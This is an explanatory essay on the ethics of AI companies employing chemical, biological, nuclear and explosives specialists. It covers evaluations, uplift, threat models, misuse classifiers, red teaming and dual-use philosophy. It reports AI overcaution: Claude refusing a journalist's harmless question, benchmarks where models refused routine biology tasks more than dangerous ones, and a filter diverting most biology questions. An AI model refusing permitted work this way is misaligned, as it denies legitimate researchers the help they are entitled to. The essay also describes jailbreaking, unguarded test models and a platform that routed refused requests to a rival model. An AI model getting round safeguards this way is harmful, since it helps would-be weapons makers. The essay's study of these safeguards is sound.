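# The Ethics of AI Companies Employing Weapons Specialists

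## What weapons specialists do at AI companies

Several companies that build large AI models employ people who know how weapons of mass destruction work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all advertised for chemists, biologists or nuclear engineers to keep their models from helping anyone build such weapons. The companies look mainly for people with experience in defence, government laboratories or nonproliferation, the effort to stop these weapons from spreading.

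These weapons are usually called CBRNE, which stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive, though many people drop the E. The five are grouped together partly because emergency responders start in much the same way with each. Fire crews called to a leaking chemical tanker or a lost hospital radiation source keep the public back, work out what they are dealing with and wash down anyone who touched it.

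The press took notice of the practice in early 2026, largely because of one job advertisement.

### The chemical weapons post

Anthropic's job posting for a *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* offered $245,000 to $285,000 a year. The duties go well beyond the rule-writing that the title suggests, and their description includes most of the terms used in the later arguments.

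Anthropic puts the design of evaluations first. An evaluation is a set of questions or tasks for a model, with a marking scheme. Google DeepMind, in *Nuclear Engineer (2 year Fixed Term Contract)*, likened its version of the job to writing exams for students. A specialist has to write the questions and, more importantly, mark the answers, because a confident paragraph full of technical names looks alarming to a layman whether or not the method it describes would work, while the one sentence that would actually help somebody may look dull.

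The company wants to use the exam to measure the model's uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the other sources they could use. Suppose twenty people who have never cooked try to make a soufflé. Ten have cookbooks and a search engine, and ten have those plus a model. The uplift is how much better the second group's soufflés are, so a model that only repeats an easily found recipe provides none. Anthropic has run small trials like this, including one described in its *Strategic warning for AI risk* that compared novices with and without a model.

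A written exam can miss tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing and can hardly pass on in writing. Bakers, for example, know by the feel of the dough when to stop kneading, and they learned this by ruining some bread. A model may score very well on a written exam while its user still fails in the lab. How often that happens matters a lot when judging a model's danger from its test score.

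Another major duty is writing threat models, which describe who might misuse a system, by what steps, and where the system could help them. These help a company decide where to put safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) breaks the job into three questions: what information is dangerous, how somebody would have to combine it to do harm, and how accurate and how frequent a model's correct answers must be before they matter. The last question matters because causing real harm usually requires combining many correct pieces of information, so a single answer that sounds dangerous may add little risk.

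In the chemical post, the threat models run from identifying ingredients through production to turning the product into a weapon. A good threat model would be worth stealing. It is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. A milder example is an accurate list of the houses on a street that stand empty every August, which is harmless in the hands of the owners' friends but would help a burglar.

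Anthropic also wants the policy manager to review users' conversations with Claude for signs that someone is breaking the rules on chemicals and explosives. This is difficult because the knowledge involved is dual-use, meaning it can serve a good purpose or help someone make weapons. Most people who ask a chatbot about toxic or explosive substances are presumably doing homework, filling in a safety form or writing a novel, and the manager has to recognise the few who aren't.

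No one can read all of the traffic, so the specialist helps engineers build detection tools. The main one is a classifier, an automated system that sorts conversations into concerning and benign, much as a spam filter sorts mail. Weapon-making is much rarer than spam, however, so even an accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one conversation in a million is a real attempt, and the classifier catches 99 percent of those while wrongly flagging only one harmless conversation in a thousand. Out of ten million conversations, it will catch about ten attempts and raise about ten thousand false alarms. Engineers would say that this classifier has high recall (it misses little) but very low precision (most of what it flags is harmless). Further filters can reduce the false alarms, but picking out the real attempts still takes someone who knows the chemistry.

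Models can also be too cautious and refuse harmless requests. In *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?*, Konrad (2026) describes asking Claude whether other companies had posted similar jobs. Claude refused to answer until he narrowed the search.

The last major duty is rapid response. When a colleague or a tool finds an urgent conversation, the specialist determines what it is about.

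Anthropic describes a good candidate as someone with a doctorate in chemistry, chemical engineering or a related field, a focus on explosives or chemical weapons, and at least five to eight years of experience in defence against them. The candidate should also understand the role of explosives in "dirty bombs", which scatter radioactive material. Experience at a national laboratory, a defence contractor or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the global ban, would help. These are preferences; the formal minimum, given in standard text that Anthropic attaches to many of its vacancies, is a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience.

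### From outside testers to permanent staff

In 2022 OpenAI hired some 50 academics and experts to spend six months trying to break GPT-4, then unreleased, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). One of them was Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering at the University of Rochester. OpenAI disclosed the exercise in the "system card" it published alongside GPT-4 to describe its tests of the model. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) highlights that the testers included specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

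Anthropic did something similar with biology in the first half of 2023, when the company and a group of leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours probing its model. They used a secure interface, with the monitoring that covers public users switched off. The experts had to learn to "jailbreak" the model, which means wording requests to get past its restrictions. That July, Anthropic and other developers made commitments, announced at the White House, to have internal and external testers check their systems for biological and cyber risks.

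Both of these early efforts relied on outsiders brought in for a project. Companies then began to employ such specialists, and Anthropic partly explained why in 2023, when it wrote that it was building a team to turn the experts' knowledge into automated tests that it could run again on each new model. A company that releases a model every few months always needs someone to write, update and grade these tests, and to review suspicious traffic every day.

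AI companies first sought weapons specialists in biology. Anthropic has said it focused on biological weapons early because the consequences could be so severe, and has pointed out that every safety framework from a leading AI company mentions biological risk. Google DeepMind appears from Konrad's account to have been looking for a biosecurity scientist by around late 2024. In early 2025, Anthropic advertised for a biologist to join its Frontier Red Team, which tests its newest models (*Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)*). OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Preparedness (Biology/CBRN)* was online by April of that year.

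Job postings for the other CBRN fields followed within months. Anthropic's *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)* had appeared by July 2025, and by September the company was also seeking someone to investigate users, in *Technical Threat Investigator, Safeguards (CBRN)*. Some jobs in the industry were temporary. Google DeepMind offered a two-year contract for a nuclear engineer and a one-year contract in *Chemist (FTC - 12 Month Fixed Term Contract)*.

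The chemical weapons post that Konrad came across in January 2026 was therefore one more step in a sequence. He found that OpenAI was advertising at the same time for a research lead on chemical and biological risk, at $460,000 or more plus equity. The BBC brought the story to a wider public in March, and Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) summarised its report. The Jerusalem Post, drawing on the BBC, put OpenAI's top pay for a biological and chemical risk researcher at $455,000. Anthropic's vacancy was still circulating at the end of April, which may mean that the company struggled to fill it or wanted more than one person.

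In July, Anthropic had 32 openings for people who would guard against misuse, including analysts for chemicals and explosives and for radiological and nuclear harms, according to Axios' *Help wanted*. The list also included jobs on financial scams and cybercrime, so fewer than 32 were weapons posts, and advertised jobs may go unfilled. The company told Axios that it employs hundreds of people who work on safety, but did not say how many of them know about weapons. OpenAI was offering a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks.

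In August, Anthropic extended its recruiting beyond CBRNE with *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026), a job that covers everything from firearms to autonomous systems that choose their own targets. In October, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* that the laboratory wanted physicists and nuclear engineers who had worked with a US government laboratory and knew arms control or nuclear stockpile policy. They would measure how much a model could help with nuclear weapons, using only demonstrably unclassified tests. Google DeepMind has also advertised for someone in London to run its threat modelling across the whole CBRN field (*Threat Modelling Lead, Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear*).

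### Testers, policy writers and investigators

Anthropic's chemical weapons manager has a wide range of duties. Most of the other advertisements describe narrower jobs of roughly three kinds, which differ in what the specialist can see and do.

Testers mainly do red teaming, which means testing a model by acting as someone who wants to misuse it. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* describes a job planning such attacks in biology, judging the results and running the company's "bio bounty", which rewards outside researchers for finding holes in the safeguards. Anthropic suggests that the biologist on its Frontier Red Team might give a model extra training to find out whether it becomes superhuman at a test the biologist has designed. A company has good reason to do this, because it wants to know what future models may be able to do before they arrive. But it also means that a tester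 may deliberately make a model better at something dangerous, inside the company, in order to measure it.

Some of the testing jobs also involve engineering. The nuclear scientist Anthropic sought in 2025 would build classifiers that distinguish civilian nuclear programmes from weapons programmes, and would join a team that tests for uplift with government laboratories and security agencies. The company has a partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile. Nationality can also matter. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* role was open only to "U.S. persons" because the work might involve export-controlled technical data. In export law, the term covers citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum.

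Policy writers decide what a model should and should not answer. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager, Chemical & Biological Risk* (2026) describes the central task as building a taxonomy, a sorted list of kinds of request and how the model should treat each. A question about how vaccines work is clearly acceptable and a request for help with a weapon clearly is not, so the policy writer's main work is classifying the requests in between. OpenAI uses these categories in training data, evaluations and monitoring, so a mistake in them can turn away many honest researchers or let through a request that the model should have refused. Anthropic concedes that a clear boundary is hard to draw for conventional weapons because the same components are used in civilian engineering. It wants candidates who can analyse weapons rigorously from open sources alone.

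Investigators examine how people use AI models. The analyst in Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026) reads real conversations and decides, often quickly, whether a user is doing benign research or making a credible attempt at harm. The job includes on-call shifts, and the post warns about disturbing material. The investigator in Anthropic's *Technical CBRN-E Threat Investigator* searches large datasets for patterns in what users do, traces suspicious ones, writes intelligence reports and deals with government agencies. An active Top Secret clearance is an advantage. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Manager, Chemical, Biological, Radiological, Nuclear, and Explosives and Advanced Weapons* lists a salary of $375,000 to $455,000 for the manager above these investigators, which is among the highest in the field.

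| Post | Company or source | Kind of work | Background sought | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity scientist, Frontier Red Team | Anthropic | Testing | Advanced biology degree or substantial research experience | $315,000–$340,000 |
| Biosafety red teaming specialist | OpenAI | Testing | Eight years of technical CBRN work | $158,400–$320,000 plus equity |
| Nuclear expert, Google DeepMind | Wilkins | Testing | Doctorate or equivalent experience; work with a US government laboratory | $174,000–$252,000 plus 15% bonus |
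| Chemical weapons and explosives manager | Anthropic | Mainly policy | Doctorate; five to eight or more years in defence against these weapons | $245,000–$285,000 |
| Conventional weapons manager | Anthropic | Policy | Applied expertise in weapons systems | $245,000–$285,000 |
| Radiological and nuclear analyst | Anthropic | Investigation | First degree in a physics or nuclear field, or experience; content moderation | $245,000–$285,000 |
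| CBRN-E threat investigator | Anthropic | Investigation | Deep expertise in a CBRN-E field; data analysis | $230,000–$290,000 |

The term "weapons specialist" covers people with very different backgrounds. The nuclear analyst could be a physics graduate who has spent a career moderating online content, while the chemical weapons manager should ideally have a doctorate in the subject. The jobs also raise different concerns. A tester may learn what a model can do with its safeguards off, and an investigator reads messages that strangers may have thought nobody would see.

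### Where people disagree

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company needs people who understand weapons-related harms, and how AI could advance them, to test its systems before releasing a model. The technology researcher Stephanie Hare has questioned whether AI systems should handle such sensitive information at all. Her question reflects a broader objection that the work spreads the knowledge it is meant to guard. Other critics think the threat is exaggerated and the hiring self-serving, because employing a weapons expert makes a company's product seem very powerful. Still others take the threat seriously but think the work belongs to governments, which have guarded this kind of knowledge for decades.

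Much of the dispute depends on facts. If a model adds little to what a determined person can already find and do, the specialists are guarding against a small risk, and it is hard to justify gathering them in one company. If it adds a lot, somebody has to do the work, and it then matters whether a chemist can turn her knowledge into a test or a filter without leaving that knowledge where a thief or a disloyal colleague could get it. The dispute also depends on how carefully companies vet the people they hire and limit their access, and on what secrecy law, export rules and the professional codes of chemists, biologists and physicists allow a specialist to do for a private employer.

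## The case for employing them

The companies' argument begins with how they train a model. They use an enormous amount of text and don't decide subject by subject what the model should learn from it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives biology as the example. The training data include scientific papers, books and online discussions, so a model that most people use for emails and spreadsheets also learns virology. On a test of troubleshooting experiments, Claude went from scoring below leading virologists to comfortably above them within a year, even though the virologists were answering questions in their own specialities.

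The knowledge is in the product before any weapons specialist arrives. The company has to decide what the model may do with that knowledge, because a model without rules answers everything. Even if the company left dangerous papers out of the training data, somebody would still have to choose which ones to leave out.

### Why the choice needs an expert

Suppose an engineering student and someone who wants to build a bomb both ask a chatbot about nuclear physics. The student has a problem set on how a reactor keeps its chain reaction going. Reactors and bombs depend on the same physics, as Anthropic points out, so the two may ask identical questions for quite a while. If the company blocks everything that mentions uranium and neutrons, the student can't do her homework. If it allows everything, the chatbot will also answer when the other person eventually asks something that no reactor course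 has any reason to cover. A layman would mistake that question for more homework, but someone who has worked on weapons has a good chance of recognising it, because she knows where the civilian subject stops and which few problems delay a weapons programme.

Anthropic drew this line with help from the National Nuclear Security Administration, whose staff spent a year testing Claude and then gave the company a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. Even with that help, it is hard to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from a would-be bomb-maker by reading their chats, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes.

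The companies have the same trouble when they test their own defences. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), most expert red teamers don't know enough about biological risk to judge whether an answer is harmful, and most biologists have no experience of getting past a model's safeguards. OpenAI therefore pairs red teamers with biologists for its most sophisticated tests.

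The companies conclude that a developer without specialists will refuse legitimate science, miss real danger, or do both. For *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), 14 experts wrote two sets of biology tasks. The 61 routine tasks came from published research but contained alarming words. One asked for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles the search for antivenoms. The 46 dangerous tasks were blandly worded, with the hazard hidden in the attached data. One asked for help producing an unnamed protein and turned out to concern a toxin. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the dangerous ones. Nearly every combination refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the dangerous ones.

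Most of those refusals came from filters that scan a request before the model starts on it, and the filters seem to have reacted to vocabulary. OpenAI's filter blocked 40 percent of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, and the model itself declined only another 4 percent. Wintermute and colleagues warn that the routine tasks aren't perfectly safe, so a cautious company might refuse some of them on purpose, though it is harder to see why it would let the dangerous ones through.

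A company also cannot make up for poor judgement by making its models refuse more. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 biology prompts at three levels of risk, and strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. Grok 4.20 was the best at telling the levels apart but ranked only seventh for how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at telling them apart than earlier versions, and it refused no more of the risky prompts.

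The tests are good evidence that filtering takes expert knowledge. But OpenAI and Anthropic already employed biologists when they released the models that did badly, so the tests are rather poor evidence that employing experts leads to effective filtering.

A change Anthropic made in the summer of 2026 is more encouraging. The company had launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions diverted to a less capable model, knowing this would annoy people with good reasons to ask. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why harmful biology is hard to separate from useful biology. Making a live vaccine means growing the germ it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on snake venom. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the filter's rules, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the filter.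 In its tests, the new filter diverted about 85 percent fewer biology questions.

That figure measures how much less the filter interferes. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no comparable figure for those it misses. The filter still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists gained much less than people asking about their lab results.

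Even a very good specialist may recognise a dangerous step in a question without being able to tell who wants it or why. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two researchers who used Claude in work on venoms and toxins, mostly presented as a search for medicines. Anthropic's classifier let most of it pass, as designed, because it targets help for novices with known biological weapons. The company concluded that no classifier can reliably identify intent in such technical work, and that the only safe way to offer its strongest biological abilities is to check the users as well. It now reserves its most capable biology model for vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI is building a similar arrangement, and concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some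 researchers doing useful work. Specialists are still needed to judge whether a laboratory's stated project makes sense, but their job then is more to vet users than to assess technical answers.

The argument also supports using specialists' expertise more strongly than it supports employing them. Civil servants provided the nuclear warning signs, and a company could in principle borrow all its specialists in this way, although it would need them every day to keep up with the traffic.

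### Ability and motive

How much this matters depends on how likely an attack is. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contains the fullest argument from inside the industry that the danger is real.

Amodei observes that killing on a huge scale takes both ability and motive, which seldom occur in one person. Somebody able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while the "disturbed loner" who might want to release one usually lacks the skill and discipline. A good enough model could supply the skill. Amodei compares this to technical support, with the model guiding an average person through a complicated process over weeks or months and helping whenever something goes wrong. He thinks models may already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in some relevant areas, a claim that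 depends on uplift trials.

Amodei also raises what he considers the best objection, that being able to do something terrible doesn't make people do it. A biological attack could easily infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and may need months of patience that most violent people don't have. He thinks an attack probably wouldn't happen as soon as it became widely possible. But he calls these deterrents "very flimsy protection", because motives change, some terrorists are patient, and it would take only one attack by any of millions of people over several years.

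This is a reasonable argument for taking precautions, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is, because nobody knows how many people are held back only by a lack of skill. Amodei's first remedy is model guardrails, including classifiers that account for nearly 5 percent of the cost of running some models, and somebody has to decide what those classifiers should detect.

One of his examples, however, suggests a risk in employing these specialists. He lists Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001, among the rare people who had both ability and motive. Ivins had the kind of background that would make someone a strong applicant for one of these jobs.

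### What a maker owes

Most people accept that a manufacturer should guard against harm it can foresee. A drug company knows that some children will find its tablets, so it fits childproof caps and employs toxicologists to find out what dose is harmful. Failing to investigate would not excuse it. Similarly, an AI company that has a duty to keep its model from helping people make weapons also has a duty to find out what would help them.

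The duty usually weakens when someone else chooses to do the harm, which is why nobody blames a cutlery firm for a stabbing. But the firm has no control over the knife by then, whereas a company that runs a model on its own computers produces every answer itself, when a user asks for it. That makes it more like a pharmacist, who can read a prescription and refuse to fill it. A company that lets anyone download its model can't refuse individual requests in this way, so it has to do more of its checking before release. OpenAI and Anthropic would also find it hard to claim that they hadn't foreseen the risk. OpenAI has said that it isn't acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection is enough, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping harmful information out of its models' answers is "central to responsible development".

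A second moral argument, made by the specialist's defenders, is that her purpose distinguishes her from the person she wants to stop, even though both may spend a morning working out how to make a chemical weapon. They compare her to a fire investigator who studies how arsonists work. Ethicists have long distinguished harm that people intend from harm that they only foresee, a distinction central to the doctrine of double effect. The specialist intends to produce a working filter, not a weapon, though she accepts some risk that her knowledge will leak. This doesn't persuade everyone, and the philosopher John Forge condemns weapons research even when its purpose is defensive.

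Good intentions are not enough to justify the work. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed that they were doing basic or defensive science. Anthropic cites this to explain why its users may not know what their own research is for. A specialist with sincere intentions can likewise be mistaken about her employer's purpose. The doctrine of double effect also permits a foreseen risk only when the good is large enough to justify it, so anyone who relies on it still has to weigh the risk against the good.

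### Weighing the chances

To compare the benefit of employing specialists with the risk, let *p* be the chance of a serious attack with the model's help over some period if the company employs none. Let *r* be the fraction of that chance that specialists remove, and *q* the extra chance of an attack because one of them leaks information, has it stolen or carries out the attack.

Suppose the chance of an attack is *p* without specialists. If employing them reduces that chance by a fraction *r* but adds a new chance *q* of an attack, the total becomes roughly (1 − *r*) × *p* + *q*. If the attacks would be equally bad, hiring helps when *r* × *p* is greater than *q*.

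Nobody has good figures for any of the three, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose *p* is 2 percent over ten years, the specialists remove 30 percent of it, and *q* is 0.1 percent. They prevent 0.6 percentage points of risk and add 0.1, which lowers the total from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. Changing any one of these numbers could mean that employing the specialists raises the total risk instead.

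| Illustrative case | *p* | *r* | *r* × *p* | *q* | Does hiring help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 2% | 30% | 0.6% | 0.1% | Yes |
| The model adds little to what attackers can do | 0.2% | 30% | 0.06% | 0.1% | No |
| Most attackers get help elsewhere | 2% | 4% | 0.08% | 0.1% | No |
| The company vets people badly | 2% | 30% | 0.6% | 1% | No |

With the starting values of *p* and *q*, the specialists need to prevent only a little over 5 percent of the danger to do more good than harm. The companies set a much higher standard for the safeguards themselves. Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI says in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that 99 percent accuracy would not be enough and that the company needs something like "near perfection". He may well be right about what it takes to release a dangerous model safely, but the specialists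 don't have to meet that standard to be worth employing.

The harms may not be equal. A thief who stole a company's threat models might pass them to a government with real laboratories, whereas a lone chatbot user has only household equipment. If a leak would be ten times as bad as an ordinary misuse, *q* is multiplied by ten, and the starting case becomes 0.6 against 1. But the formula also leaves out the legitimate research that a better filter lets through, which is a benefit even if nobody ever plans an attack.

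The easiest mistake is probably to overestimate *r*. It has to measure only attacks that don't happen at all, and a refusal may just send someone to another model. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, and Anthropic found that the platform's developers had built a way to send refused questions to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. If filters stop 60 percent of attackers and half of those get what they need elsewhere, *r* is 30 percent.

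Another of Anthropic's cases gives some reason for a higher estimate. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu in mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but safeguards on the better models limited the researcher to the company's weakest ones, which mainly gave clerical help. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in either case meant harm, so although both cases show how people get around a filter, they aren't evidence that an attack was prevented.

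### The company made the problem

An obvious objection is that Anthropic needs a chemical weapons expert only because it built a model that can provide information about chemical weapons. On this view, the calculation is too favorable to the company because it treats *p* as given, when the company's own product is part of the reason *p* is as high as it is.

This argument doesn't work against hiring specialists, because a company that has raised the risk has a stronger duty to reduce it. It is a much better argument against building the model. To judge that decision, we should compare the risk with the chance of an attack if the company had never built the model. If that chance were 0.5 percent, the company in the starting example would have tripled it to 1.5 percent even with its specialists. It would deserve limited credit for keeping the chance from reaching 2 percent.

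The usual reply is that rivals would build the technology anyway. Amodei writes that if one company doesn't build it, "others will do so nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. OpenAI expects that some other organisations won't take the same precautions. If Amodei and OpenAI are right, the risk without Anthropic's model might be 1.9 percent instead of 0.5, and a careful company that brought it to 1.5 percent would be reducing it.

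This may be true, and competition in the industry makes it plausible. But it is also convenient for developers to believe, and because each can say it about the others, together they produce the race they all describe as inevitable. An arms dealer's claim that someone else would have made the sale is usually a weak defence too.

The reply also weakens the case for hiring. The more easily rivals can supply an equally good model with fewer safeguards, the less harm one company's specialists prevent, because a user the company refuses can go to a rival. A company that justifies building its model by pointing to its rivals therefore has to accept a lower *r*. It can avoid this problem if its model is clearly better than the alternatives, so that a refused user gets less help elsewhere, or if the rivals adopt similar safeguards.

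AI companies have taken some steps towards shared safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that the leading developers have committed to researching, implementing and sharing protections against biological misuse. Anthropic has also offered other companies its approach to the nuclear classifier through the Forum. These steps are voluntary, however, and Amodei describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each company can save money by removing its classifiers. He doesn't think any single company can solve this, and wants governments to require transparency first and perhaps more specific protections later.

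Hiring the specialists is also harder to separate from building the model than it looks. Anthropic says that starting with a very broad biology filter brought forward the release of Fable 5 by weeks or months. Good safeguards make a powerful model safer to sell, so a chemist who joins to restrain the technology may also help the company release it.

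## The objection that the work spreads the knowledge it guards

When the BBC reported on Anthropic's chemical weapons job in March 2026, Stephanie Hare asked whether it is ever safe for AI systems to handle such information. Taken broadly, her question is about the models themselves, and dismissing the company's chemist wouldn't remove what a model has learned from public text.

A narrower version of the objection does apply to the chemist. She knows what the public text leaves out or gets wrong, and her job is to turn some of that knowledge into documents, test questions and marks. If this material leaks or ends up in the model, she will have helped the people her employer wants to stop. In terms of the earlier comparison of risks, the objection is that *q*, the extra danger specialists bring, is bigger than the companies assume.

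### How the knowledge could get out

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) classified the ways true information can do harm, and three of his types matter most here. Specific details, such as the blueprint for a bomb, are a data hazard. A general idea can be an idea hazard even without the details, because a capable physicist who hears that fission can power a bomb may work out the rest. Pointing to a known fact that an attacker might have overlooked among thousands of others creates an attention hazard.

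Every fact in a written threat model may come from a library, but the specialist who writes it picks out the few that matter and puts them in order, which saves an attacker most of the search. Bostrom points out that the better defenders get at finding their own worst weaknesses, the more their conclusions would help an enemy. Scientists at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, faced this problem when they simulated smallpox attacks on cities. The simulations sharpened a debate about whether to vaccinate everybody or only selected groups. But one of the scientists said they would be "a terrorist recipe" in the wrong hands, as Enemark recounts in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*.

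Test sets carry a similar risk. The questions show what worries the company, but most of the risk is in the marking scheme, because it contains the right answers.

Expert knowledge could also reach the model through its training data. Engineers who build a classifier need examples of conversations it should catch, and the best examples come from people who can tell which requests are plausible. If those examples later end up in a general model's training data, the model may learn what the classifier is meant to block. The Jerusalem Post reported warnings that attempts to harden models could expose them to more weapons data in this way, even if their makers instruct them not to use it. Outsiders can't easily check whether or how often this happens, because companies publish little about their training data.

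The danger depends on how much the expert reveals. If she only marks a model's answer wrong, the engineers learn that it fails, but if she corrects the faulty step, they learn how to do it. Marks alone are safer but still carry some risk, because engineers often train models by rewarding answers that score well. A model trained on a weapons expert's marks could arrive at the right answers without her writing one down. Anthropic has suggested that a biologist might do this deliberately, training a model until it is superhuman at her own test, though this work is meant to stay inside the company.

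Testers also use versions of a model with the safeguards off to find out what it can do, since otherwise they would mostly be measuring how often it refuses. An employee could misuse such a version, or an outsider could steal it. But a thief who stole the ordinary version could probably train it to stop refusing, so the main added risk is that people who already have access will be tempted to misuse the unguarded one. The unguarded version contains no more weapons knowledge than the ordinary one, unless the testers have added some.

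Advertising these jobs creates mainly an attention hazard, because it draws notice to the harms a company worries about. Anthropic told Axios that it makes its job titles specific in order to name the exact harm. An attacker learns little from such advertisements, since everybody has heard of chemical weapons. A report that named the step at which a model had helped its testers most would be far more useful to an attacker.

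Keeping everything secret has drawbacks too. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression can draw attention to what it is meant to hide, as when the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir, and made it a bestseller. He also quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that access to secrets brings status and power, so people who have it tend to overrate the danger of publishing. If a company kept all its test results secret, the public would have to take its word on both the danger and the remedy.

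Bostrom's list shows where to look for harm, but he doesn't try to estimate how common or serious these hazards are. He thinks the best response is often to carry on as if they didn't exist, because ignorance can be more dangerous than knowledge.

### When to leave the work undone

*Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, by the philosophers Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid (2007), examines when a scientist should hold back. The dilemma arises when research could do great good, but someone other than the researcher could use it to do great harm. In one example, Australian scientists trying to control plagues of mice by making the animals infertile accidentally produced a much deadlier mouse virus. Their results might have helped someone make a human disease deadlier.

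Miller and Selgelid start with a presumption in favour of research, because knowledge and free inquiry are valuable in themselves. They rule out work whose ultimate purpose is to stockpile or use biological weapons, and would also rule out dual-use research with a high probability of causing substantial loss of life. That leaves a large grey area between prohibited and harmless research, where somebody has to weigh the benefits against the danger. A crude measure of the danger is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its severity, so that a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths counts the same as ten certain deaths.

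They don't trust this arithmetic very far. Probably nobody could have predicted the mouse virus, and attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. *q* is similarly hard to estimate. A company can list the ways a threat model might leak, but any probability it puts on them is close to a guess.

Miller and Selgelid's discussion of evidence is more useful. They consider a proposal by Susan Wright, a critic of biodefence research, that nobody should create a dangerous organism to study a threat for which there is no evidence. They agree that creating a threat that exists only in a scientist's imagination is unnecessary and too risky. But they ask what should count as evidence, how immediate the threat has to be, and whether the new organism would be more dangerous than the threat it was meant to counter.

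By this standard, most testing of AI models is easy to defend, because the specialist is putting dangerous questions to a model that already exists and that millions of people may soon use. Giving a model extra training to see what its successors might do is harder to justify, because the tester creates an ability that the product doesn't yet have. Past models have improved steadily, which is some evidence that the ability will come anyway, and better evidence than a guess about what a terrorist might invent. But the experiment still makes the danger arrive sooner.

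Telling defence from offence is hard in biology, and it may be harder with software. Miller and Selgelid note that intentions are very difficult to verify, so they look for physical signs. If a laboratory needs only a small sample to test a vaccine but keeps enough for a war, the quantity reveals an offensive purpose. A threat model has no such sign, because a single copy is as useful to a thief as to a defender.

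Some would rather look for an alternative than weigh the benefits of publishing a result against the risks. Scientists could publish the result in a form that doesn't let others repeat the experiment, and share the rest in confidence with people who can build a defence. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* (2025) makes looking for such alternatives part of a researcher's duty. An AI company can similarly publish a model's test score and keep the questions private, or test the model on harmless tasks that need similar skills. A specialist who writes out a dangerous procedure when a harmless substitute would have worked takes an unnecessary risk, even if her intentions are good.

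The idea that some knowledge should stay scarce also supports hiring her. Miller (2018), in *Dual Use Science and Technology, Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, argues for a degree of "collective scientific ignorance", at least among the general population. An AI model that explains anything to anyone would severely undermine such ignorance, and a good filter helps preserve it. Someone who accepts Miller's principle also has reason to limit what the specialist writes down.

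The people involved could easily treat these risks as another department's problem. The philosopher Thomas Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, calls the scientific version of this attitude isolationism, the view that scientists may decide what to study without judging how others are likely to use the results. A weapons specialist can hardly take that view of a model whose likely uses she assesses for a living, but she might take it of her own test set if she thinks the security team is responsible for storing it and management for publishing it. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn’t Enough* (2026) argues against judging research by the researcher's intent alone, because the people who organise, govern and reward the work share responsibility for its consequences. It also warns that using "dual use" as an accusation makes scientists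 keep quiet about risks. A company that wants its chemist to say when a test is too dangerous to run therefore has to make it easy for her to do so.

### Does the case against weapons research apply?

In *Designed to Kill*, John Forge objects to weapons research itself, regardless of how likely it is to end badly. He holds that taking part is wrong because the main purpose of the research is to produce the means to harm people. He rejects the usual justification, that a country needs weapons to defend itself or deter an attack, arguing that no weapon is inherently defensive. The same handgun can be used to stop a burglar or rob a bank, however good its supplier's intentions. For the same reason, he thinks no weapons research is purely defensive.

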